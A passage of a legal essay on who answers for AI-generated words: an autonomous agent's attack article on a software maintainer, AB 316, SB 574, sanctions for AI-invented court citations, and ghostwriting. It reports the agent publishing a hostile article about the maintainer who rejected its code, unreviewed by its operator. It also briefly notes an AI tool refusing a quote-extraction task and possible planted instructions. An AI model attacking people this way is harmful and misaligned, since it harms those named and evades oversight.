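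Shambaugh thinks it matters little to the public whether the operator ordered the attack, because either way AI has made personal attacks easy to make and hard to trace. But it matters a great deal for liability, because an operator who ordered a false accusation would be in much the same position as one who wrote it. If the operator is telling the truth, a court would have to decide what they owe for words they had never seen.

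### Whether the article was defamatory

Defamation law differs between US states, but a claimant generally has to prove a false statement of fact, its publication to someone else, fault, and often harm.

A defamation claim over much of the article would fail on the first point, because US courts protect opinions unless they imply facts that can be proved false. Calling a maintainer insecure is an opinion about his motives. The article's main factual claim, that Shambaugh closed the request because it came from an AI agent, was roughly true. Shambaugh writes that the article also presented hallucinated details as facts, and a defamation claim would have to rest on those. He and HIIG's *The bot that bit back* (2026), by researchers on AI and communication, both call the article defamatory, but the extracts Shambaugh quotes are mostly insults.

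Publication is easier to prove, because the article was on a public website. The operator had told the agent to create the website and post on it often, so they could not easily argue that somebody else was the publisher. Section 230 probably would not protect the operator, because it covers only information from another "person or entity", and an AI agent is neither. Volokh and Bambauer also argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that it does not protect AI-generated content.

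A claimant who is a private individual usually has to prove that the publisher was negligent, while a public figure has to prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. Shambaugh was probably a private individual, since few people outside programming knew his name, and a publisher cannot turn somebody into a public figure by attacking him.

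If a similar agent attacked a senator, the senator's libel claim would probably fail. An operator who did not know an article existed could not have known it was false, so reading less would give the operator more protection. Courts do count deliberate avoidance of the truth as actual malice, but they look for signs that the publisher suspected a particular statement was false. The operator's instruction "You respond, dont ask me" shows indifference to everything the agent wrote. RonNell Andersen Jones, a law professor at the University of Utah, told Columbia Journalism Review that the law will "surely find a way" to impose liability for AI libel. She thinks the challenge will be to shift attention to the state of mind of the AI's creators.

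Under a negligence standard, the same indifference counts against the operator. The court would ask what a reasonably careful person would have done before letting software publish articles about named people. In February 2026, hobbyists had hardly any established practice against which the court could compare the operator's conduct. But the operator could have told the agent to hold any post that named someone until the operator had read it, which would have taken a few minutes a week.

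The operator's legal position worsened after the article was published. Under an old common-law rule, someone who knows of a defamatory notice on property they control and unreasonably leaves it there can be liable for its continued publication. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a California court applied the rule to a tavern where a bartender had delayed removing a message about a woman from a toilet wall after her husband complained. MJ Rathbun's operator controlled the agent's website and eventually posted their own statement there, so by then they could have taken the article down.

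English law would be tougher on the operator in one respect, because a claimant does not ordinarily have to prove fault, though they must prove serious harm to their reputation. One of the hardest open questions, according to Tedone (2026) in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, is who, if anyone, is the publisher of an AI-generated statement.

### Negligent supervision

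HIIG distinguishes responsibility for a particular statement from responsibility for running a system that can produce harmful statements. It suggests that the second may fit better when no human decided what the agent would write. On this view, the operator would be at fault for running an agent with a public blog, a combative personality it could rewrite, and no review.

The operator is only partly comparable to an employer, because an employer is automatically liable only when an employee commits a legal wrong, and an AI agent cannot commit one. Shambaugh would have to show that the operator was careless, like an employer who ignores warnings that an employee is violent.

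Shambaugh would also have to show that the harm was foreseeable. He believes SOUL.md was "primed for drama", but he also quotes the writer Theahura, who called it "a very tame configuration". The tamer the instructions were, the less reason the operator had to expect an attack. Shambaugh's remark that he knew of no earlier case also helps the operator. Anyone who copied the set-up today, after months of press coverage, would have a weaker excuse.

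The agent argued in a GitHub comment that an operator can do little to correct an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its prompt. This is wrong, because the operator could have required approval for each post, removed the agent's access to the website or switched it off.

Courts are wary of claimants who try to avoid the limits of defamation law by presenting a complaint about damaging words as a different kind of claim. Evidence that the agent was poorly supervised would therefore help Shambaugh mainly to prove negligence in a defamation claim. A separate claim for poor supervision would be more useful to someone whose files an unsupervised agent had deleted.

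### The developer's position after *Walters v. OpenAI*

A claimant who cannot sue the operator might try to sue the company whose model generated the text. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models, so Shambaugh would first have to find out which company's model generated it.

A Georgia court's ruling in *Walters v. OpenAI*, of May 19, 2025, would then make the claim difficult. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely told him that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) sets out three separate grounds on which Walters lost:

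1. **Meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. OpenAI had warned users about errors, ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the document, and he established within an hour and a half that the accusation was false.
2. **Fault.** Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. The court refused to treat the release of a chatbot that sometimes makes mistakes as negligence in itself, because this would amount to strict liability. Walters was also a public figure and could not show actual malice.
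3. **Damages.** Walters admitted that the output had not harmed him.

The first ground would protect the developer of MJ Rathbun's model less well, because people who read the article on a website had seen no warning from the developer, and some believed the article. The third would depend on what harm Shambaugh could prove. The second would be a serious obstacle for him. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, points out that a company as dominant as OpenAI largely sets the industry standard by which courts judge it, though he thinks the case was too weak to teach much about stronger ones.

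Later claimants have done better, at least in the early stages. On July 24, 2026, Google failed to get a defamation suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck dismissed (Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026)). In September a federal judge let part of a suit by the author James Keene proceed. Keene alleges that Google's AI-written search summaries kept making false claims about him, including that he was serving a life sentence, long after he told the company they were wrong (Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026)). If he proves this, Google will find it harder to deny fault than OpenAI did, because Walters never asked for a correction. A German court has gone further and held Google liable for false summaries, reasoning that they were its own words (Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable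 For False Claims* (2026)).

In all three cases, Google's own AI tools produced the statements and Google presented them to the public. The company behind MJ Rathbun's model supplied text to an agent that somebody else had configured and connected to a website, so it could argue more easily than Google could that the operator was the publisher.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the case about bereavement fares, a tribunal in British Columbia called the airline's attempt to blame its chatbot "a remarkable submission". The airline also argued that the passenger, Jake Moffatt, should have followed a link to the correct policy. The tribunal replied that it made no difference whether information came "from a static page or a chatbot". It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and therefore ordered it to pay C$812.02.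 The decision, from a small claims tribunal, binds no other court. The case was also easier than MJ Rathbun's, because an airline clearly owes a duty of care to a customer who asks about fares on its website, whereas the operator had no relationship with Shambaugh.

California has since written the principle into law with AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46* (Public.Law), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability, raise other defences, and present evidence of other people's comparative fault, which lets a court divide damages by each party's share of the blame.

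The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no successful examples of the defence that the law removed, and cited Air Canada's argument as a failed attempt to use it. TechNet, an industry group, feared that the bill would impose strict liability. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) answered that the bill did not change the basis for liability, so claimants would still have to prove their case. Legislators then added the passage on comparative fault and other defences.

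That passage makes the ban narrower than it first appears. If California law applied, MJ Rathbun's operator could not defend themselves by arguing that the agent had acted by itself. But they could argue, with much the same evidence, that nobody would have expected a coding agent to attack a maintainer. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the final analysis of the bill, describes the bill as closing off the argument that an AI acted unforeseeably. But the law's text expressly allows evidence about foreseeability, and a court would follow the text. The ban would matter most if the operator had been careless but claimed that the agent's own "decision" broke the link between the carelessness and the harm.

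The operator could also blame OpenClaw's developers, whose default file invites agents to rewrite their own personality, or a stranger, who could have planted hostile instructions in something the agent read. The Assembly committee wondered whether owners of rogue AI would argue, as employers do about employees, that the AI had acted outside the scope of its duties. That argument seems very similar to the defence the law prohibits.

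AB 316 does not settle what counts as fault when a person never saw the text. The Assembly committee listed defamation among the intentional wrongs and asked how such claims apply when an AI is the source, while the final analysis listed it among claims based on negligence. Both are partly right, because the standard of fault depends on whether the claimant is a public figure.

### Contracts that an agent makes

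Operators will find it harder to dispute fault when an agent agrees to buy something. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed their actions. The federal E-Sign Act prevents courts from rejecting a contract just because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. The drafters were thinking of automated ordering systems, but the definitions are broad enough to cover an AI agent.

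These laws now matter to ordinary consumers. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. They can send emails and make purchases through accounts the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). If a gardener connects her shopping account and the agent orders 40 bottles of weedkiller instead of four, the seller can argue that she gave it the power to buy. A private instruction to spend no more than $50 would probably not release her from the purchase, because the seller could not have known about the limit.

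Under the uniform act, a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can cancel if the agent gave no chance to correct it and the person acts promptly. The act has no similar rule for someone whose own agent made the error, so the gardener would have to rely on the seller's returns policy, on consumer protection law, or on showing that the seller knew or should have known that the order was a mistake.

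Software makes it difficult to say who knew what. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered cryptocurrency trades made by two sides' programs at about 250 times the market price, after a fault on the trading platform. The platform cancelled the trades, and the court held that this broke its contract. Because the program followed fixed rules, the judges decided whether one side had known of the mistake by looking at what the programmer had in mind when he wrote it. An agent based on a language model doesn't follow fixed rules in that sense, so its programmer's thoughts would reveal little about a particular order. A court might look instead at what the user told the agent to do and at what the seller could see.

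### A named reporter and an unnamed operator

Two days after MJ Rathbun's article appeared, the technology site Ars Technica published a report on the affair with quotations that Shambaugh had never written or spoken. Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, said he had been working in bed with a fever when an experimental AI tool refused to extract quotations from Shambaugh's blog, apparently because the post discussed harassment. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, ended up with paraphrases, and did not check them against the original (TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026)).

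The outlet's editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, apologised on February 15 and withdrew the article. Edwards took "full responsibility" and said his co-author was not to blame. By the end of the month he had lost his job (Dupré, *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*). He is a poor example of a moral crumple zone, because he could have checked the few quoted sentences against a public blog post. But his editors also published the quotations without catching the error, and Fisher called it a failure of the outlet's standards.

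The fabricated quotation that Shambaugh reproduces is close to what he thinks. US law treats an altered quotation as defamatory only if the change materially alters the meaning and damages the speaker. Ars Technica therefore probably owed him no money, but it still had to explain itself. Shambaugh thinks accountability worked here, since readers knew whom to blame and the outlet had a reputation to protect.

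Shambaugh could not hold MJ Rathbun's operator to account in the same way. GitHub's terms make the owner of an automated account responsible for it but do not require the owner's name to be public. The EU's guidance that agents should name the person they act for came months later and works only if people follow it. He wants laws that make agents traceable to their operators and require platforms to enforce this.

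The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists the agent's deployer as unknown, and no report naming the operator had come to light by early December 2026. Shambaugh wrote at first that it is impossible in practice to find out whose computer runs such an agent. That is true for a private individual, but a court could order GitHub, or the companies whose models the operator used, to hand over email addresses, payment details and connection records. US courts usually require some evidence that a claim is sound before they unmask an anonymous speaker, and a claim over an article made up largely of opinions might not meet that test.

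Shambaugh does not seem to have tried. He told the operator that he was not upset, and he later withheld clues about their location because he did not want a witch hunt. He asked them to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive. In California and many other states, people have one year to sue for defamation, so where that limit applies, he has until February 2027.

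## Lawyers who sign court papers drafted by AI

A lawyer who files a paper in a US court must sign it, whereas MJ Rathbun's operator could publish through an agent without giving a name. The court must strike a paper that stays unsigned. Whoever signs vouches for the contents, no matter who or what wrote them, so it is easy to find somebody responsible for an AI-drafted brief full of invented cases. Judges have had more trouble assigning responsibility when one lawyer used the AI, another signed and a third was supposed to be supervising them.

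### What a signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers papers in federal civil cases, and section 128.7 of California's Code of Civil Procedure is the state's close equivalent. Both require at least one lawyer to sign each pleading or motion personally, or the party to sign if they have no lawyer. According to the text of section 128.7 in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), anyone who presents a paper certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims, and that the factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to get it.

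A signer's honest belief is not enough if a reasonable lawyer would have checked. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that a signer could not leave the check to a trusted subordinate or partner. It also held that Rule 11, as then worded, allowed sanctions against the signer but not the signer's firm. A 1993 amendment allowed sanctions against firms, and both rules now normally hold a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations.

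The word "reasonable" allows some excuses. The committee that drafted the 1983 version of Rule 11 said a court could consider how much time the signer had and whether he relied on another lawyer.

### *Mata v. Avianca*

The first well-known case began with a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca. The passenger's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a brief. He was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it. LoDuca did not check the cases it cited, and at least six of them did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge could not find them, the two men filed purported copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

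On June 22, 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined both lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also made the lawyers write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of such decisions, records that Castel punished them for failing as gatekeepers and then choosing to "double down". Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, and he suggested that the case would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem promptly.

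### Dividing blame among several lawyers

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), the firm Butler Snow was defending Alabama's former prisons commissioner. William Cranford drafted two motions, his colleague Matthew Reeves added citations from ChatGPT, and Cranford filed them. Neither lawyer checked the citations, and five were "completely made up". The motions also carried the name of William Lunsford, whom Associated Press' *Lawyers reprimanded over AI-written court filings* (2025) describes as the head of the division.

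Judge Anna Manasco gave all three lawyers the same punishment. The order of the Northern District of Alabama (2025) publicly reprimands them for making false statements to the court, removes them from the case and refers them to the Alabama State Bar, which can discipline them. She also ordered them to show the order to their clients, opposing lawyers and judges in other cases. ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers* quotes her view that fabricated legal authority warrants more than "the reprimands and modest fines that have become common".

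Manasco did not sanction the firm itself or two other lawyers, who had not worked on the motions. The retired judge Artigliere (2025) points out in *When AI Policies Fail* that Butler Snow had an AI committee and written AI policies. Those precautions protected the firm but made its lawyers look worse. Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025) reports that Manasco cited the firm's repeated warnings in explaining why a fine and a reprimand were not enough.

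According to the Central District of California's order in *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer named Copeland at the firm Ellis George used AI tools to produce an outline, which he sent to lawyers at K&L Gates. They put its research into a brief, and apparently nobody at either firm checked that research. Copeland had not told the K&L Gates lawyers that he had used AI, and they had not asked.

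About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong. Checking all 27 at five minutes each would have taken two and a quarter hours. Michael Wilner, the retired judge handling the dispute as a special master, questioned two of the citations. K&L Gates then sent a revised brief that still contained several AI errors. Wilner wrote that the false authorities had almost persuaded him.

Wilner ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 jointly. Mealey's *Special Master Imposes $31,100 In Costs After Attorneys’ AI Briefing Errors* (2025) breaks this down into $26,100 for Wilner's fees and $5,000 for the other side's costs. Wilner sanctioned no individual. He accepted the lawyers' apologies and, according to the ABA Journal, called the affair "a collective debacle". He also struck the brief and refused the evidence the plaintiffs had asked for, which hurt the clients although they had done nothing wrong.

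In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented legal authorities, but sanctioned only two of them. The third was local counsel, a lawyer based in the district who files for colleagues from elsewhere. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that he had received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility.

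The other decision, *Leiske v. Kidd*, came from Delaware's Court of Chancery. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a lawyer who learned that his brief attributed nonexistent quotations to real cases. His correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court made him pay $2,500 personally and did not penalize the firm.

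| Case | Whom the court sanctioned | Whom it spared | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata* (2023) | The AI user, the signer and their firm | Nobody involved | $5,000 |
| *Lacey* (2025) | Both firms | The individual lawyers | $31,100 and loss of the brief |
| *Johnson* (2025) | The AI user, the lawyer who filed and the supervisor | The firm and two uninvolved lawyers | Reprimand, removal from the case and referral to the bar |
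| Delaware federal court (2026) | Two lawyers | Local counsel | $3,000 sanctions |
| *Leiske* (2026) | The lawyer | The firm | $2,500 |

The decisions in the table are easier to reconcile than they look. In *Lacey*, neither firm did the check, and each could assume that the other had. Making both pay gives each a reason to ask the other next time. In *Johnson* and *Leiske*, the firms had warned or trained their lawyers, and the lawyers went ahead without a proper check.

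But a policy is easy to write, and a firm that has one can still give its lawyers too little time to follow it, much as the garden shop gives its employee five seconds a draft. Before sparing a firm because it has a policy, a judge should therefore ask about workloads as well as training.

The Delaware local counsel comes closest of these lawyers to being a moral crumple zone. He had little time and had probably not chosen the tool, but he could still have refused to file or asked for more time. The judge found a violation but did not fine him.

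### A brief its author did not reread

In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), one lawyer told the California Court of Appeal that he had drafted the briefs himself, used ChatGPT to improve the writing, and then run the result through other AI tools to look for errors. He did not read the final text before filing it. Of the 23 quotations in the opening brief, 21 were fabricated, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026).

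The lawyer said he had not known that AI often invents sources. The court fined him $10,000 and published its opinion as a warning. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 574* (2026), the court said that no filing should contain a citation, from AI or any other source, that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified".

No human had reviewed the final version of this brief before it reached the court, even though a lawyer wrote the first draft and so seems more involved than one who only approves a machine's draft. The European Commission's guidance on AI text addresses this problem by requiring the review to cover the final version.

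The opposing lawyers had also missed the fabrications, so the court refused to award them their costs. An opponent who stands to gain from finding a mistake may be a better check than any available to the shop's customers, but opponents sometimes fail to look.

### Discipline and repeat offences

A judge can punish lawyers for what they do in a case, and the state authorities that license lawyers can suspend or disbar them. In November 2023, Colorado's disciplinary judge suspended Zachariah Crabill for a year and a day. He had to serve only 90 days of this if he completed probation. Crabill had discovered before a hearing that ChatGPT had invented cases in his motion. He said nothing to the court and, when the judge asked about the errors, blamed a legal intern. As in *Mata*, the dishonesty made the offence much worse.

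Some lawyers have repeated the error after a warning. In April 2026, the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who cited more false authorities after promising that it would not happen again (Scientific American, *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*). *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (Masnick, 2026) describes a corrected brief that contained more fake cases. In September, a federal judge in Massachusetts removed a California lawyer from a case over three filings with inaccurate or fictitious citations and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs (Law360, *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*).

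### California's SB 574

California responded with a statute, SB 574. The Assembly passed it 75 to 0 on August 31, 2026, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026), and the governor signed it on September 30. *New California Laws Taking Effect In 2027 Target AI, Social Media, ICE* (Maxwell, 2026) lists the statute, which takes effect on January 1, the state's default start date for new laws.

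The act prohibits lawyers from delegating the practice of law to generative AI. Those who use it to assist them must:

- take reasonable steps to verify its output, including all case and statutory citations, and correct any errors;
- disclose its use to the court "for all documents submitted to the court"; and
- keep confidential information out of AI systems that unauthorised people can access.

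The act does not define "delegate" or "the practice of law", so the ban on delegation may be narrower than it sounds. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes it as a ban on "fully handing over" core work such as drafting briefs. A lawyer who signs an AI-drafted brief after a five-second look has arguably handed the work over fully, but one who reads it, checks the authorities and changes the argument probably has not.

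The act also amends section 128.7 to prohibit any citation that "an attorney responsible for submitting the pleading has not personally verified". Earlier versions, which CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026) reproduces, followed *Noland* and required the attorney to have "personally read and verified" each citation. Legislators removed "read and" in the final amendments, so a lawyer might now argue that confirming in a database that a case exists is enough. That check would have caught the invented cases in *Mata* but not the misdescribed ones in *Leiske*. The separate duty to verify AI output would still apply, and it is hard to verify what a case decided without reading at least part of it.

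The same amendment changed "the attorney" to "an attorney", so when several lawyers are responsible for a filing, apparently only one of them has to check the citations. This suits the way firms work, but it could recreate the problem in *Lacey* if each lawyer thinks another has checked them.

The citation rule has two further gaps. It mentions only attorneys, so it does not seem to apply to people who represent themselves, though they must still make a reasonable inquiry. Section 128.7 also excludes discovery motions, which concern the exchange of evidence before trial. The motions in *Johnson* were discovery motions, and because Rule 11 has the same exclusion, Manasco relied on the court's inherent power to punish misconduct. The new rule covers "any other paper filed in any court", which conflicts with section 128.7's exclusion, so a court will have to decide which prevails. The general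 duty to verify AI output applies either way.

A lawyer must disclose the use of AI even if she has checked every word. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, published text doesn't have to be labeled if it has been properly reviewed. Judges can use the disclosure to decide which filings to check for invented cases, a need newspaper readers may not have. But if nearly every lawyer uses AI for something, nearly every filing will carry a notice, and the notices will no longer help judges decide which ones to check.

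### Whether the existing duties were enough

Wayne Stacy of the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology called the bill largely "duplicative", according to Holland & Hart's *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law?*. Lawyers already owed duties of competence, confidentiality, supervision and honesty towards the court, and the American Bar Association had explained in 2024 how these apply to AI. The courts in *Mata*, *Johnson*, *Lacey* and *Noland* all imposed sanctions without a special law.

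Holland & Hart, a law firm, replies that court orders and ethics opinions vary from place to place and that a statute is more uniform and enforceable. This is a fair point about disclosure, which only some judges required, but it is weaker for invented citations, because a statute, section 128.7, already applied throughout California.

A better defence of the citation rule is that it replaces a judgement with a fixed task. Under the old wording, a lawyer could argue that it was reasonable to trust a colleague or an expensive research tool. Now the question is whether a responsible attorney verified the citation. *California AI rules for lawyers and arbitrators pass senate, head to assembly* (Adams, Klein and colleagues, 2026) quotes the bill's author, Senator Tom Umberg, as saying that responsibility and judgement "remain firmly with the professional". That was true before the act, so the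 change should mainly leave less to argue about.

### Why blame is easier to assign here

Because a lawyer signs the paper, the court has a person to question, which Shambaugh never had. Lawyers also accept a duty to check when they join the profession, so nobody has to work out from scratch what care they owed. An invented case is also an unusually clear error, because a judge can search for it in a few minutes, whereas it may take a vet and a chemist to show that a weedkiller harmed a dog.

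Not every case has all of these features. In *Leiske*, a named lawyer had a professional duty, but the error was a misleading account of real cases, and a reader could discover this only by reading the cases. A false summary is also easier to defend than a false citation, because competent lawyers can disagree about what a decision means.

Blame also looks simple because the signature rule leaves out the developer. Courts can use it to sanction lawyers, firms and parties, but not the company whose system invented the case. Some developers sell their tools for legal research. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found that such tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they retrieve documents before they answer. Newer tools have probably improved. The rule leaves open whether somebody else should share the cost of an error. A lawyer who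 bought one of these tools might have a contract claim against the seller, but she would still have to answer to the judge for what she signed.

Applying the lawyers' rule to other partly automated accounts would therefore take more than adding a signature. The shop could put its employee's name under every reply, and customers would then know whom to blame. But that wouldn't give her the time, the training or the right to refuse that make it fair to blame a lawyer.

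### Whether sanctions have reduced the errors

By November 23, 2026, Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, had identified 2,334 cases worldwide involving AI hallucinations in legal filings (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He includes a case only if the court dealt with the AI material in more than a passing remark, so the total omits fakes that nobody noticed and many that lawyers quietly withdrew. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

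AI hallucination cases kept increasing despite the publicity around *Mata*. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reports that the count rose from 149 in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, more than two years after Castel's fine. *Lacey*, *Johnson* and *Noland* were all in the news by then. The use of AI was growing quickly, so sanctions may still have prevented some errors.

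The number of cases began to fall in 2026. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. The count fell 19% from the first quarter to the third. The latest figures will probably grow, because Charlotin finds some decisions months late. His total rose by 693 between the Assembly committee's analysis for July 1 and late November, but only 493 of the cases he had found by late November dated from the third and fourth quarters, so the other 200 or so must have been older.

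Even so, the count fell while more lawyers were using AI. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, who are law students working at firms, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The share of AI-assisted filings that contain invented cases has therefore probably fallen faster than the count.

Charlotin credits the decline mainly to better AI models and tools. Heavy sanctions and wide publicity came well before it, which supports his view. Repeat offenders such as the Alabama lawyer also suggest that warnings often fail to change habits, and experiments on over-reliance help explain why. But sanctions may have worked indirectly, by leading firms to buy citation checkers and train their staff.

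Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves would help to separate the explanations, because better models should reduce errors in both groups, while the threat of losing a licence affects only lawyers. Charlotin records which kind of party used the AI, so the comparison is possible, but it would miss errors like those in *Leiske* unless courts had read the cited cases and noticed that a brief misdescribed them.

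## Ghostwriting, authorship and who answers for another's words

Outside the courts, people often put their names to words somebody else wrote, and usually no rule makes them check the text first. The public accepts this from presidents but condemns it in medical researchers. Both conceal a writer, so concealment alone can't explain the difference. It matters more whether the named person really adopted the text, whether readers expected a ghostwriter, and whether somebody can answer for the result. An AI draft can meet all three conditions, but the garden shop's five-second approvals clearly meet only the last.

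### Political speeches

Politicians use speechwriters partly because they lack the time or skill to write every speech themselves. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) lists both among the usual reasons for ghostwriting. A president has normally read a speech, and often changed it, before delivering it in public, so listeners can fairly treat it as his position. He deceives nobody by not naming his speechwriters, because listeners know he employs them.

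A president answers for the speeches that others write for him. In January 2003, George W. Bush told Congress that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa. In July the White House conceded that the claim should not have been in the speech. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, accepted blame because his agency had approved the text, and Stephen Hadley, the deputy national security adviser, did so because he had forgotten that the CIA had asked him to remove a similar line from an earlier speech. Bush then told reporters, "I take personal responsibility for everything I say." The blame that Tenet and Hadley accepted did not release him from his own part.

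### The hormone therapy papers

Wyeth, which made the hormone therapy Prempro, paid a company called DesignWrite to produce medical journal articles about its products. Fugh-Berman (2010), in *The Haunting of Medical Journals*, used documents from a lawsuit to reconstruct the procedure:

1. DesignWrite wrote a first draft and sent it to Wyeth.
2. It worked Wyeth's comments into a second draft.
3. It sent this draft to the academic whose name would appear on the article, and put any comments into a third.
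4. It helped to submit the article to a journal and drafted replies to the reviewers.

DesignWrite charged $20,000 for a review article, and later $25,000. Fugh-Berman, who had been a paid expert witness in the litigation, found no evidence that the academics received money for signing, though they gained a publication.

Ghostwritten articles were sometimes finished before they had a named author. *Ghostwriting* (2009), by the editors of *PLoS Medicine*, quotes an email in which a DesignWrite writer thanked colleagues for approving some manuscripts and added that there was still "no word on authors" for one of them.

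The message could also be decided before the article was written. In 2000, planners discussed an article questioning whether progestins, one of the two types of hormone in Prempro, cause breast cancer. DesignWrite gave its writer points to include, and the published article found no physiological basis for blaming progestins. It appeared in 2003, a year after a large randomised trial showed that hormone therapy increased the risk of breast cancer and stroke and did not prevent heart disease. More than 14,000 plaintiffs brought claims against Wyeth over breast cancer.

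Many of the hormone articles were misleading, so they don't show whether ghostwriting an accurate article would be wrong. A dispute over glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup, is a better test. In late 2025, a toxicology journal retracted a review article from 2000 that had found no risk to human health. According to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025), an employee of Monsanto, which developed Roundup, proposed in an internal email that the company write a new paper and that outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". In the email, which became public in 2017, the employee recalled that Monsanto had handled the 2000 article the same way.

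Sixty-six researchers want the journal to reverse the retraction because they see no evidence of scientific weakness in the article, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026). The journal's editor has refused. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, points out that the acknowledgements thanked Monsanto's scientists.

The editor has the better argument. In his notice, he criticised the article for relying on unpublished Monsanto studies when other studies existed. Doctors and regulators read a review article because somebody has already decided which studies to trust, and they can't check that choice without repeating much of the work. If the manufacturer made that choice, the academics' names mislead readers even if every sentence is accurate.

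### Accounts run by staff

In November 2009, Barack Obama told students in Shanghai that he had never used Twitter, although an account in his name had more than two million followers. In 2011 his campaign announced that he would add "-BO" to the posts he wrote himself. Readers could then tell that his staff had written the rest.

The people in charge of a company account may have to answer for a post they never saw. During a presidential debate in October 2012, an employee posted a joke about Obama's dead grandmother from the account of the appliance maker KitchenAid. Cynthia Soledad, the head of the brand, apologised, said that the employee would no longer post for the company, and took "full responsibility for my team".

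Soledad had not adopted the joke, yet few people would call it deceptive for a company to let its staff post without her approval. How much a named person must adopt depends on what readers think that person is vouching for. Readers expect a KitchenAid post to be written by some competent employee, but they expect the academics named on a medical review to have weighed the evidence.

### The conditions applied to AI drafts

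A politician who studies an AI draft, changes it and delivers it has adopted it as fully as if a speechwriter had written it. A shop employee who takes five seconds to approve an AI's claim that a weedkiller is harmless to dogs has not adopted the claim, because she could not have checked it against the product label in that time. Customers who see the shop's name on a safety claim can reasonably expect that someone there has checked it.

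Editing a draft is better evidence than approving it that someone has adopted its words, but an editor may still leave the most important choices to the writer. DesignWrite promised one academic, Sandra Leiblum, "complete editorial control". She found many factual errors and too much emphasis on hormones, and agreed to be an author only after DesignWrite had made her many changes. Fugh-Berman nevertheless lists the published article among those that promoted Wyeth's messages. Leiblum could correct the draft, but Wyeth and DesignWrite had chosen its subject. An AI draft may influence its editor in a similar way. Draxler and colleagues cite research in which software suggestions changed what people wrote even when the suggestions did not match those people's opinions.

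Readers' expectations are harder to determine. In February 2023, staff at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College emailed students about a fatal shooting at another university, with a note at the end crediting ChatGPT. Students objected and the college apologised. The staff had disclosed their use of AI and could answer for the email, but students had expected them to write the condolences themselves. Many of them would probably not mind AI drafting a routine email, such as one about parking.

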